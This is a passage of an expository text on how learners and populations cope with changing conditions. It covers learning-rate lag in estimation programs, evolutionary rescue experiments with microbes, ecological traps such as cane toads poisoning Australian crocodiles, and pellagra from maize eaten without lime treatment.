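In the worked example, $sG = 0.02$, so the population closes 2% of the gap each generation. Many learning programs use a similar rule. Suppose a program estimates a shop's average daily sales, which rise by $k$ each day. Actual sales scatter around this average, so each day's figure is a noisy observation of it. The program moves its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new observation.

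If the estimate is $L$ below the true average, an update leaves a gap of $(1-\eta)L$ on average, and the next day's rise adds $k$. The gap stops growing when $L = (1-\eta)L + k$, so the steady lag is

$$L = \frac{k}{\eta}.$$

This is the population's formula with $\eta$ in place of $sG$.

A large $\eta$ shortens the lag but makes the estimate follow random scatter. Each update multiplies the estimate's old noise variance by $(1-\eta)^2$ and adds $\eta^2$ times the variance of the observations, $\sigma^2$. The two effects balance when the noise variance is

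$$\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2.$$

The average squared error is the squared lag plus the noise variance. For $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the two settings compare as follows.

| | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lag | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Noise variance | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Average squared error | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Average squared error if sales stop rising | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The faster learner has a much smaller error while sales rise, but its error is more than three times the slower learner's when sales are level. If the observations are noisy enough, with $\sigma^2$ above about 7, the slower learner has the smaller error even at $k = 0.1$.

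The best $\eta$ thus depends on how fast conditions change, and that speed may itself vary. Engineers who tune a system during a quiet period will favour a small $\eta$ because it minimises errors at that time, but it also gives the system the longest lag when conditions start to change.

### Limits on learning under drift

The trade-off does not come from this particular rule. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a classifier whose inputs keep the same distribution while the correct rule for labelling them changes gradually. This is a slow, continuous concept shift. They asked how much the rule may change between one labelled example and the next if the learner's error is to stay below $\varepsilon$. For two standard families of rules, they proved that no method can tolerate a drift rate above a constant times

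$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{v},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension from the previous section, a measure of how flexible the family is. More computing power does not help.

A rough argument gives the same expression. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, a learner needs about $v/\varepsilon$ examples. If the correct answer changes for a share $\Delta$ of the inputs between one example and the next, it changes for up to $\Delta v/\varepsilon$ of them while the learner collects its sample. The oldest examples are then wrong about that share of inputs, which has to stay below $\varepsilon$, so $\Delta$ has to stay below $\varepsilon^2/v$. Leaving constants aside, a learner with $v = 10$ that may make 10% errors can tolerate a change in one input per thousand between examples. Halving the permitted error to 5% cuts the tolerable change by a factor of four, to one input in four thousand.

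Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2015), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, allow the environment to change gradually, in jumps or in any other pattern, and limit only the total amount of change. They call this total the variation budget, $V$. A learner makes one decision in each of $T$ rounds and receives noisy feedback. Its regret is the extra cost it incurs compared with someone who knows the best decision in every round. For a broad class of problems, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to

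$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The average regret per round is therefore proportional to $(V/T)^{1/3}$. If the environment changes by a fixed amount per round on average, the average regret never falls to zero, however long the learner practises. Cutting the change per round to an eighth only halves the average regret.

One method that achieves this rate restarts an ordinary learning algorithm at fixed intervals and discards everything it learned before. With an interval of $B$ rounds, the regret per round is about $1/\sqrt{B}$ from having little data and about $BV/T$ from outdated data. If $V/T$ is 0.001, both are about 0.1 when $B$ is 100. A much longer interval would increase the total regret because more of the data would be outdated, and a much shorter one would increase it because there would be too little data.

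Both results assume that feedback keeps arriving. A learner that gets the correct answers months late, or never, will do worse than these limits suggest.

### Where evolution and machine learning differ

Evolution and machine learning are less alike than their shared formula for lag can make them look. A program corrects itself just as readily with a lag of 10 as with a lag of 1, but a population with a lag of 10 may already be extinct. A population's speed of evolution depends on how much better some members do than others, while its survival depends on how many offspring its members have in absolute terms. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that a population may therefore evolve quickly while it is dying out.

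The sales program corrects its estimate by comparing it with an observation, which does the program no harm, whereas selection corrects a population only through deaths and missing births. Engineers can also often let a program make its mistakes on old data or in a simulation, an option wild animals don't have.

Engineers also choose $\eta$ and can change it quickly. A population's genetic variance comes from mutation, mating and past selection, and it tends to fall when the population shrinks, just when the population most needs it.

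Many deployed models, however, do not adapt at all between rounds of retraining. Their $\eta$ is zero, so their lag grows by $k$ at every step, whereas the lag of even a slowly evolving population eventually levels off.

For the same reasons, software has no natural critical rate like the one that follows from a population's growth rate, so somebody has to decide how large an error is acceptable. If a task can tolerate a lag of 2, a learner with $\eta = 0.1$ can follow a target that moves by up to 0.2 per step, ignoring noise. Nothing in the program indicates when the target is moving faster than that.

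### Evolutionary rescue after a sudden change

After a sudden change, a population can die out before it adapts. If natural selection restores growth in time, biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995) introduced the idea in *When Does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* and found that rescue requires a large enough starting population and a small enough initial mismatch with the new environment.

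The numbers from the moving-optimum example illustrate both conditions. Suppose the optimum jumps by 3 standard deviations and then stays there. The population closes 2% of the remaining gap in each generation, so it needs about 20 generations to reduce the lag to 2 standard deviations, when it starts growing again. By then it has shrunk to about a third of its original size. After a jump of 5 standard deviations, it needs about 45 generations and shrinks to less than 0.02% of its original size. A population of a million would have about 160 members left, and a population of 10,000 would have about two and would probably die out by chance.

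If the optimum moved the same 5 standard deviations at 0.02 per generation, the move would take 250 generations, and the population could grow the whole time. The difference in outcome is entirely due to speed.

Rescue can also depend on a single gene, as it often does when insects or bacteria evolve resistance to a poison. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, model a population of $N$ that shrinks by a fraction $c$ in each generation. Before the ordinary type disappears, it produces about $Nu/c$ resistant mutants, where $u$ is the mutation rate. Most new mutants die out by bad luck. If resistant types grow at a small rate $b$, each has a chance of only about $2b$ of founding a lasting line. The probability that at least one succeeds is roughly

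$$1 - e^{-2Nub/c}.$$

With $u$ at one in a million and both $b$ and $c$ at 0.05, a population of a million produces about 20 resistant mutants and has an 86% chance of surviving. A population of 100,000 produces about two and has an 18% chance. For a population of 10,000, the chance is 2%.

These figures count only mutations that arise after the change, but some resistant individuals may exist beforehand. Orr and Unckless show that existing mutants are more likely than new ones to rescue the population when they initially make up more than $u/c$ of it, or 20 per million in this example. A population's survival can therefore depend on variation that had no use before the change.

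If a few resistant individuals are present at the start, the average rescued population in the example still falls from a million to about 6,300 after some 115 generations before it starts to recover. The total follows a U-shaped curve because the ordinary type is dying out while the resistant type is still rare.

### Sudden stress in the laboratory

Biologists can use microbes to test hundreds of times whether a population adapts before it dies out. Bell and Gonzalez (2009), in *Evolutionary Rescue Can Prevent Extinction Following Environmental Change*, exposed hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes to a concentration of salt that normally kills them. Some recovered within 25 generations. Populations below a threshold size did not recover, because they were unlikely to contain resistant cells and more likely to die out by chance.

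A later yeast experiment, *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change depends upon the history of stress*, tested whether earlier exposure to stress helps populations survive. Populations of two related species lived for about a hundred generations at various sublethal salt concentrations and were then moved to a lethal one. Populations from saltier conditions survived more often in one species and less often in the other. Mild stress therefore does not reliably prepare populations for severe stress, and its effect can differ even between closely related species exposed to the same stressor.

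Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, separated the effect of genetic diversity from that of population size. They grew eight populations of the bacterium for about 100 generations, pooled them, and started new populations either from the diverse pool or from single cells taken from it. They exposed sixty of these populations to one of three doses of streptomycin. After 53 hours, 60% to 80% of the diverse populations had survived, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of the clonal ones. Nearly all the survivors were resistant at the end, and nearly all the populations that died out had still been sensitive when last sampled.

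A second experiment varied the volume of the culture, and so the number of bacteria. Of the small populations, 3 of 47 survived, compared with 25 of 48 that were about seven and a half times larger. The single-gene formula fits this reasonably well. Given that 6.4% of the small populations survived, it predicts that 39% of the large ones would, and 52% did. One or two more survivors among the small populations would have closed the gap.

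Populations that later recovered also declined more slowly beforehand. In the larger cultures, this difference was already present on the second day, as resistant cells spread in the populations that would recover. It could therefore be measured during the decline, but only by counting cells.

### Stress that rises at different speeds

The experiments above use one sudden change, so they test rescue but not the critical rate. In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) raised the concentration of the antibiotic rifampicin at different speeds for hundreds of populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They then took mutations that had arisen under slow change, built strains with every combination of them, and measured how each strain grew at different doses.

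Some of the combinations that evolved under slow change could not evolve under fast change. Suppose a bacterium needs two mutations to survive a high dose, and either one alone lets it survive only a medium dose. If the dose rises slowly, bacteria with one mutation spread at the medium dose, and some of their many descendants acquire the other. If the dose jumps to the high level, the single mutants die before that can happen. Fast change therefore shortens the time available and also removes the intermediate steps that make some solutions possible. The moving-optimum model does not capture this second effect because it represents adaptation as a smooth process.

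Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, compared fixed schedules more directly. They raised the antibiotic dose given to *E. coli* by 25%, 50% or 100% every day for up to 14 days. Each schedule had 24 separate lines of bacteria, eight for each of three antibiotics. On the fourth day, all three schedules reached the dose that inhibits ordinary *E. coli*.

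Every line on the 50% and 100% schedules died out before the end. But the faster schedules also reached far higher doses, so the extinctions alone don't show that speed killed the lines. From the fourth day to the fourteenth, ten doublings multiply the dose by about 1,000, while ten increases of 25% multiply it by about 9.

Comparing the schedules at the same dose avoids this problem. All the lines on the 25% and 50% schedules reached the clinical breakpoint, the concentration at which doctors classify bacteria as resistant, but only 4 of the 24 on the 100% schedule did. The dose reached the breakpoint on day 7 in the fastest schedule, on day 9 in the middle one and at about the end of the experiment in the slowest. Since the bacteria could adapt to this dose when they had more time, speed is the best explanation for the failures.

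Jahn and colleagues also estimated the fastest rate at which the bacteria could adapt. They grew four further lines per antibiotic across a range of doses and each day continued only with bacteria from the highest dose that still allowed clear growth. Whenever the dose on a fixed schedule exceeded what all four of these lines could tolerate, every line on that schedule died out. After 14 days, tolerance had risen about 170-fold for amikacin and 15-fold for tetracycline, an average increase of about 44% and 21% per day. Bacteria can therefore survive a schedule with one drug that would wipe them out with another.

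At the clinical breakpoint, lines from the slower 25% schedule also grew faster than those that had adapted at full speed. Jahn and colleagues think the milder pressure allowed more selection for faster growth.

These experiments support the qualitative prediction that populations survive slow change and die out under fast change of the same kind. They are weaker evidence for the formula $G\sqrt{2rs}$, which assumes that many genes with small effects shape the trait, while the resistant strains of Jahn and colleagues carried about two mutations each. None of the experiments measured $G$, $r$ and $s$ beforehand and used them to predict how fast conditions would have to change for a population to die out.

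### From microbes to wild populations

Microbes have an advantage over plants and animals because their populations are so large that new mutations arise often. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) estimates that in an untreated patient with HIV, any given single-letter mutation in the virus's genome arises many times a day. In plants and animals, such a mutation arises in about one in 100 million copies of the genome per generation. In a population of 1,000 animals with two copies each, it would take about 50,000 generations to appear. Mating can combine existing variants in new ways, but an endangered species usually doesn't have time for a new variant to arise.

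Generation time matters just as much. With the daily dilutions that Jahn and colleagues used, a 14-day experiment covers about 60 generations. For an animal that breeds at age five, 60 generations take 300 years. Walters (2019) describes the fear that, under climate change, only the most numerous, fertile and short-lived organisms will adapt in time.

Laboratory populations also lack some ways of coping that many wild animals have, such as moving elsewhere or changing their behaviour within a lifetime, so a failed rescue in a test tube may be too pessimistic a guide to wild animals. But wild animals also face competitors, predators and several stresses at once. A competitor already suited to the new conditions can take over the habitat before the resident species has adapted. *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* cites this kind of complexity, along with repeated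 extreme events, as a reason it remains hard to make robust predictions from findings about rescue.

The moving-optimum model is also hard to test in the wild. Kopp and Matuszewski calculate that biologists would need almost 800 animals from each of two populations to have an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the suggested limit for a whole generation. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* uses the model to compare the actual lag of wild populations with the largest lag they could bear, which requires several separate estimates.

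Substantial lags seem to be common. Brady, Bolnick and colleagues (2019), in *Causes of maladaptation*, cite a calculation in which a population's average was at least one standard deviation from the inferred optimum in 64% of cases. A changing environment is one possible cause, but newcomers from elsewhere can also pull a population away from its local optimum. In the worked example, a lag of one standard deviation still allowed 7.5% growth per generation. Whether such a lag harms a real population depends on how fast that population can grow and whether the environmental change is still accelerating.

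## Field studies of animals that meet new foods and surroundings

Biologists in the field can often watch an individual animal make a mistake that a population's average lag doesn't show. The animal follows a cue that served its ancestors well, and lays its eggs where they die or eats something that kills it.

Animals usually can't tell in advance how many young they will raise in a place or whether a food is safe, so they rely on cues that used to go with good outcomes. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where these cues lead animals to bad choices because people have suddenly changed the environment. It uses "ecological trap" only for poor choices of habitat. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) treat traps as the most severe kind of mismatch between cues and rewards, in which animals may prefer the option with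 the worst outcome.

### What a study has to show

An animal that does badly in a new habitat isn't necessarily in a trap. It may have had nowhere better to go, or stronger rivals may have driven it out of the good places. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, therefore set three tests:

1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or at least like both equally.
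2. Survival or reproduction differs between the habitats.
3. The animals do worse in the habitat they prefer, or like equally, than in another one available to them.

In one framework, a habitat is a "severe trap" when animals prefer it to a better one, and an "equal-preference trap" when they can't tell the two apart. An animal can be trapped without preferring the worse habitat, because one that chooses at random between a good and a bad site ends up in the bad one half the time.

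Preference is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose a good wood has room for 30 pairs of birds and 100 pairs arrive. The strongest 30 take the wood and the other 70 crowd into poor scrub nearby. A biologist who only counts nests would conclude that the birds prefer scrub. Biologists get better evidence by watching where migrants settle first, where dominant animals live and whether they return the next year, or by running experiments that offer animals a choice.

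Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that other researchers cited as evidence of one. Eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and five passed all three tests. Two of those five had only one study plot per habitat, which left three strong cases. Eighteen papers relied on the density of animals, nests or territories. Five used artificial nests, which can show how often predators raid a spot but not whether any bird would have chosen it.

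Many of the 45 studies had other aims, so a study that failed the tests may still have involved a trap. Robertson and Hutto concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. The figure of five out of 45 describes the early literature and can't be used to estimate how often animals fall into traps.

### Asphalt and beer bottles

Two of the three strong cases involve insects that look for water. Light reflected from a pond is horizontally polarised (its waves vibrate mostly parallel to the surface), and mayflies use this to find somewhere to lay their eggs. Some asphalt roads polarise light in the same way, and more evenly than a stream does. In field experiments from 1998 that Robertson and Hutto describe, mayflies were more attracted to such asphalt than to water. All eggs laid on a road die. Dragonflies make the same mistake with pools of waste oil, even when clean water is close by,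 and get stuck. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, mention caddis flies that mate and lay eggs on panes of glass.

The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* shows the same failure in courtship. Gwynne and Rentz reported in 1983 that males were trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. The glass is the colour of a female's wing cases, and its small moulded bumps reflect light much as her surface does. The bottle is also far bigger than any female. This short field report gives much better evidence of the males' attraction than of the harm it did them. By the 2006 tests, it would count as a suggestive case.

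Biologists call the asphalt and the bottle supernormal stimuli because they trigger a stronger response than the natural stimulus does. Such a response can evolve easily. As long as the strongest polarisation mayflies encountered came from water, preferring stronger polarisation worked well, and there was no selection for an upper limit. Hein and colleagues' neural networks failed in a similar way, becoming more confident far from the training data, though this happened because of how they were built.

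The mayfly's cue is unusually well understood. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) write in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* that the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps are mostly poorly known. That makes it hard to predict which new object will fool which animal.

### Cane toads and the lethal first meal

A predator that eats the wrong prey can die, a greater loss than the one clutch a mayfly loses by laying its eggs on a road. In *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) applied the idea of the trap to invasive species and discussed two ways native animals can respond, evolution and learning. In Australia, a predator's first attempt to eat a toxic cane toad can kill it, leaving no time for either.

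In 1935, Australians released cane toads from the Americas in Queensland to control sugar cane pests. The toads failed to do so, but have since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres. Glands behind their heads release a poison that attacks the heart. Australia has no native toads, and many of its predators eat frogs. Lizards and crocodiles that have never met a toad treat it like a large, slow frog, and many die within minutes of trying to eat one.

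All four conditions for a hazard hold here. The prey is new, eating it is the wrong response, and the predator doesn't notice the mistake until the poison is in its blood, when it is too late to correct it. The predator is able to learn. Many animals avoid a food for months after it has made them sick once, but they have to survive the sickness first.

*Taking the bait* (Aiyer, Bell and colleagues, 2022) cites declines of more than 90% in two large lizards, the yellow-spotted monitor and Mertens' water monitor. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) cites falls of 65%, 70% and 77% in freshwater crocodile populations in tropical Australia outside its own study area, Danggu Geikie Gorge. Regular boat surveys at the gorge recorded no dead crocodiles from 2011 to 2017. After the toads arrived in 2019, rangers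 found 60 dead crocodiles that year and 63 the next, about a third of the estimated population each time.

*Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (Pelletier and Coltman, 2018) uses the toads as an example of an evolutionary trap. Feeding trials suggest the trap is not severe, because inexperienced predators do not seem to prefer toads. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* (Aiyer, Shine and colleagues, 2022) reports that wild crocodiles that had never met toads took 290 chicken necks and 262 detoxified toad parts when offered equal numbers of both. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* (Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine, 2020) describes a similar test on monitor lizards. At sites without toads, 60% of the lizards ate a toad leg, fewer than ate the harmless food.

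A predator with no preference for toads can still die from eating one. If a lizard has a 60% chance of eating any toad it meets, it has a $1 - 0.4^3$, or 94%, chance of eating at least one in three meetings. (This assumes that every lizard has the same 60% chance at each meeting. If 40% of lizards always refuse toads, those 40% survive.) A mildly wrong response can therefore be as dangerous as a strong preference when the animal repeats it often and a single error is fatal.

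A comparison of the two lizard species in Pettit and colleagues' study also suggests that the speed of learning matters. Inexperienced lizards of both species were equally likely to eat a toad leg, but in earlier trials that the paper cites, all the yellow-spotted monitors ate a second toad and none of the lace monitors did. Lace monitors are still common in many places that toads invaded long ago, while yellow-spotted monitors remain rare. Faster learning is a plausible explanation, but two species are too few to prove it.

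### Making the first encounter survivable

Ward-Fear and colleagues tried to teach crocodiles to avoid poisonous toads before eating one killed them. With the Bunuba Rangers, who are among the area's Indigenous custodians, they put out 2,395 baits across four gorge systems in north-western Australia as the toads moved through. Each bait was a fresh toad carcass with its head, poison glands and internal organs removed, injected with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. The team hung the baits just above the water for five nights in a row at each site and filmed many of them with automatic cameras.

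On the first and last nights, a chicken neck hung beside each toad. If crocodiles had merely been full by the fifth night, they should have ignored both. The clearest result came from a crowded, isolated set of pools, where crocodiles ate 96% of the toad baits and 92% of the chicken on the first night, but 26% of the toad and 76% of the chicken on the fifth. Full stomachs may explain some of the drop, but most of it was specific to toads.

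Across all sites, the share of toad baits eaten fell from 92% on the first night to 52% on the third and then levelled off. It fell faster in isolated pools than in those connected to long stretches of river. Ward-Fear and colleagues think that untrained crocodiles kept arriving in the connected pools and took the baits that trained ones now refused.

The best data on survival come from Danggu, which the team baited in 2021, and from Roundwater, a group of pools five kilometres downstream that they did not bait. The table gives the number of dead crocodiles and their share of the local population.

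| Year | Danggu, baited in September and October 2021 | Roundwater, never baited |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no count |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12 (about 6%), of which 3 after the baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report that deaths at Danggu fell by 95% immediately after baiting. That figure overstates the effect of the baits, because it comes from comparing the last weeks of one season with whole earlier years. Toads kill crocodiles from about July to November, and nine of the 12 deaths in 2021 came before baiting ended. Over the whole year, deaths fell by about 80%, and some of that drop came too early for the baits to have caused it. After two years with many deaths, many of the crocodiles most likely to eat toads may already have been dead, and others may have learned to avoid toads by eating a small one.

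The death rate at Roundwater stayed high, which is evidence against the idea that the danger had simply passed. But Roundwater held only about 20 crocodiles, so each death changes the rate by about five percentage points. Ward-Fear and colleagues wanted more unbaited sites but decided against them because they expected the crocodiles there to die. At the three other baited sites, they found eight crocodiles killed by toads before or during the first baiting and none in the following year. Those sites had no unbaited neighbour for comparison, and toads have left some crocodile populations elsewhere largely unharmed.

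The team could not recognise individual crocodiles on camera, so they don't know whether the animals that ate baits were the ones that survived. They also did not offer untreated toads, so a crocodile might have learned to avoid salty toad meat but kept eating live toads, although the low death rate afterwards makes this less likely. The results are strong evidence that wild crocodiles learn to refuse the baits, and fairly good evidence that this saves lives, though how many is uncertain.

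A simple model shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a crocodile meets lethal toads at a rate $a$ and baits at a rate $b$, eats whichever comes first, and learns from a single bait. The chance that the lesson comes before the poison is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If baits and toads are equally common, half the crocodiles learn in time. If baits are nine times as common, 90% do. If the baits are put out before the first toads arrive, nearly every crocodile that finds one learns in time. Ward-Fear and colleagues therefore recommend baiting just before the invasion front. They also expect the problem to ease once toads breed at a site, because young toads carry little poison and crocodiles can learn the same lesson from them without baits.

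The crocodiles' learned avoidance can fade. When the team baited two of the sites again in 2022, crocodiles took many baits on the first night, but uptake then fell faster and further than in 2021. Many of these animals had probably eaten baits the year before and needed a reminder.

### When learning or evolution follows the wrong signal

Surviving a mistake helps an animal only if what it learned still applies the next time. In *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, Kloskowski (2021) studied red-necked grebes, water birds that nest on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Ponds that farmers stock with newly hatched fish offer little food in spring but plenty when the chicks hatch. Ponds with year-old fish look better in spring because some of the fish are the right size for adult grebes. But these fish are too big for the chicks, and most of the insects and tadpoles are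 gone, so many broods starve.

Of 40 grebe pairs that had nested on a bad pond, 33 moved the next year, compared with 12 of 53 on good ponds. Of the 33, 25 went to a pond that had been good the year before, and many had inspected their new pond in advance. But the farmers move fish between ponds, and the share of ponds that changed type from one year to the next ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the place and year. If good and bad ponds change equally often, last year's quality predicts this year's better than chance when fewer than half of the ponds change, and worse than chance when more than half do. Moving did not measurably improve the birds' breeding success.

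The grebes' rule would probably have worked in a lake, where conditions change slowly. The birds noticed and corrected the error, but the correction took a year, and by then the ponds had often changed again.

Evolution can go wrong in the same way, as Singer and Parmesan (2018) showed in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*. They followed an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly in a Nevada meadow. The butterflies originally laid their eggs on a small native plant, blue-eyed Mary, which often withered before the caterpillars finished feeding. Cattle ranching brought in a European weed, ribwort plantain, which stayed green longer, so more caterpillars survived on it. Over the following decades, the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs only on plantain.

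In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew around the plantain and shaded it, the caterpillars became too cold, and the population died out within about three years. Blue-eyed Mary was still growing in drier parts of the meadow where the grass did not spread, so the butterflies could have survived if some had kept their old preference for it, much as rare resistant cells rescued some of the laboratory populations. The grass later thinned out, and in 2013 and 2014 new butterflies colonised the meadow and laid their eggs on the native plant.

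The plantain was a suitable new food at first, and the butterflies adapted well to it. Adapting left them dependent on grazing, which people could stop in a single season.

Mortier and Bonte complain that researchers are quick to diagnose traps without knowing how the animals chose beforehand, and name the butterfly study as an exception. They observed the onset of a trap themselves in laboratory populations of spider mites, which lived on tomato plants but preferred cucumber when they had the choice. Over ten generations, the mites' ability to live on tomato evolved faster than their preference. By the end they did better on tomato than on cucumber but still preferred cucumber, even in lines where the experimenters bred only from mites that had chosen tomato.

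### Animals that cope

Aiyer, Bell and colleagues note that most birds, rodents and invertebrates suffer no harm from cane toads. Some native ants eat the toads without ill effect, and black kites avoid the poison glands by flipping the toads over and eating the innards.

Vulnerable predators can also change quickly. In trials by Aiyer, Shine and colleagues near Kununurra, where toads had arrived eight years earlier, crocodiles took 19 pieces of chicken but only 5 of toad. They also took 83% of their food from over the water, compared with 39% among crocodiles that had never met toads. Hunting in the water may be safer because a crocodile can rinse its mouth immediately. The numbers are small, and the crocodiles near Kununurra took few baits of any kind, so other differences between the regions may have contributed.

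Pettit and colleagues tested monitor lizards at 41 sites along two routes, 1,300 and 2,500 kilometres long. No lizard ate a toad leg at the sites where toads lived, whether the toads had been there for five years or for more than eighty. This refusal seems to begin soon after toads arrive and to last.

Such surveys include only the survivors. If all the lizards that eat toads are dead, the rest will look like fast learners even if none of them learned anything. Adult crocodiles, however, do seem to learn most of their wariness, since hatchlings from places where toads had killed many crocodiles were just as willing to eat toads as hatchlings from elsewhere. In quolls, which are cat-sized marsupial predators, part of the wariness is inherited, since the young of quolls from areas with toads are less likely to eat toad meat. Black snakes now show less interest in toads, tolerate the poison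 better and have smaller heads, which stop them from swallowing the largest toads.

When the first encounter with a new food is mild, animals can learn to be wary of it without help from conservationists. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, compared crimson-spotted rainbowfish from rivers that toads had occupied for about 60 years with fish from a river without toads. Fish from the toad rivers attacked toad tadpoles less often, but they also attacked harmless native tadpoles less often, giving up good food to stay safe. After five short daily encounters with toad tadpoles, the inexperienced fish became about as wary of native tadpoles as the fish from the toad rivers.

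In another test with bitter food pellets, only the fish from the toad rivers clearly reduced their attacks. Caller and Brown conclude that living with toads has made these fish better at learning to avoid bad food. The test used 12 wild-caught fish from each group, so it can't rule out that the fish's own earlier experience made the difference.

Animals can also avoid a distributional shift by moving with their climate, which keeps the conditions they meet closer to those they evolved in. Pelletier and Coltman cite an analysis of more than 1,700 species whose ranges had shifted towards the poles by an average of 6.1 kilometres per decade as the climate warmed.

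The cane toad has itself thrived in unfamiliar surroundings, but it is an exception. Caller and Brown write that the vast majority of introduced species die out within a few generations. That fits the view that unfamiliar conditions are dangerous, although many introductions start with very few animals, and small groups often die out by chance even in a suitable place.

### How often animals fail

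None of these studies gives a rate of failure, because biologists choose which populations to study and have good reasons to choose dying ones. Suppose 10 of 100 populations in altered habitats are trapped. If researchers publish on 80% of the trapped populations and 10% of the others, the literature will cover eight trapped populations and nine that are doing fine. A reader would conclude that almost half of all such populations are trapped, when the true share is a tenth.

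Robertson and Hutto's review contains hints of such a bias. Researchers had cited all 45 papers as evidence of a trap, although most of the papers could not show one. One describes goldeneyes, ducks that preferred certain nest sites near the shore and the forest edge and suffered no detectable harm. Of the five studies that passed every test, four found a severe trap and one an equal-preference trap. Severe traps may really be more common, but they are also easier to notice and make a better story.

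Biologists can also miss failures. On the Daly River in northern Australia, daytime surveys early in the dry season found no effect of toads on freshwater crocodiles. Spotlight surveys later in the season found that crocodile numbers had fallen by 64%. Ward-Fear and colleagues suspect that the toads had mainly killed small crocodiles, which observers rarely see by day. Researchers could estimate the toads' effect much better by counting all the predators in a region before toads arrive and tracking what happens to each one than by collecting more striking cases. The counting methods would need to work for every size and species.

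## Studies of people facing new diets and unfamiliar emergencies

A crocodile learns that toads are dangerous only by swallowing something harmful, but a person can learn which foods are dangerous from a neighbour or a recipe. Some foods are safe only after a particular treatment, which cooks often use without knowing what it does. This knowledge is easily lost when traders take a food to a new place, because they may never have seen how people cook it.

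### Maize without lime

The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America treated maize with an alkali before they ate it, a practice called nixtamalization. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes the traditional method, in which cooks boil the kernels in water with wood ash or lime (made by burning limestone) and let them steep overnight. They then drain and wash the kernels and grind them into dough. The lime softens the kernels and loosens their skins, so cooks had a reason to use it unrelated to health.

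The treatment also prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin (vitamin B3). The body takes niacin from food or makes it from tryptophan, an amino acid in milk, meat and eggs. Most of the niacin in cereals is chemically bound, and *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* estimates that the body can use only 25% to 30% of the bound forms. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which alkali released 8% to 65% of the niacin in maize.

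People who eat little besides untreated maize cannot absorb most of its niacin, and they get too little tryptophan to make up the difference. After some months they develop a rash on skin exposed to the sun, then diarrhoea and dementia, and they may die without treatment.

The cooks who invented the lime method didn't need to know why it helps, and researchers disagree about the reason. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* reports the view that a better balance of amino acids matters more than the released niacin. Frank (2022), in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, says lime helps by making the tryptophan usable.

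Traders brought maize, but not the lime treatment, to Europe and Africa. Grinding and boiling had been enough for the grains people there already knew. The Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal identified pellagra among peasants in 1735, and it later spread through Italy, France and central Europe. In Africa, maize gradually displaced more nutritious crops such as finger millet because it produced more calories per acre.

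Frank, a doctor in south-western Tanzania in the late 1970s, cured pellagra within days with a cheap injection of B vitamins. The same patients typically came back a year later, when the dry season had again left their villages with only stored maize.

### An epidemic from an apparently unchanged diet

In 1906, pellagra began to spread through the American South, where poor people lived on cornmeal, biscuits, molasses and fatty salt pork. The cornmeal had changed, but opponents of a dietary explanation reasonably objected that poor families had eaten these foods for generations without getting the disease.

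The Beall degerminator, a milling machine patented in 1900 and 1901, removed the oily germ of the kernel, which turns rancid. The new meal was finer and kept longer, so mills could ship it long distances by rail. But removing the germ also removed much of the niacin. A family that switched to this meal would have seen no reason to worry, since it looked like a better version of what they already ate. Frank considers the machine the probable trigger of the epidemic, though the evidence is circumstantial.

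Clay, Schmick and Troesken (2017), in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South*, examine another cause of the disease, the region's dependence on cotton. Cotton took up land that could have grown food, so people bought cornmeal from the Midwest. In six South Carolina mill towns, almost 60% of residents ate shipped cornmeal every day, compared with 12% who ate local meal daily.

Clay and her co-authors tested this explanation using the spread of the boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton, through the Carolinas between 1917 and 1922. Farmers in infested counties planted more food, and pellagra deaths fell most where people had grown the most cotton. Deaths from other diseases did not fall in the same way. Food crops were less profitable than cotton, so rising incomes are unlikely to explain the improvement.

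### Goldberger's experiments

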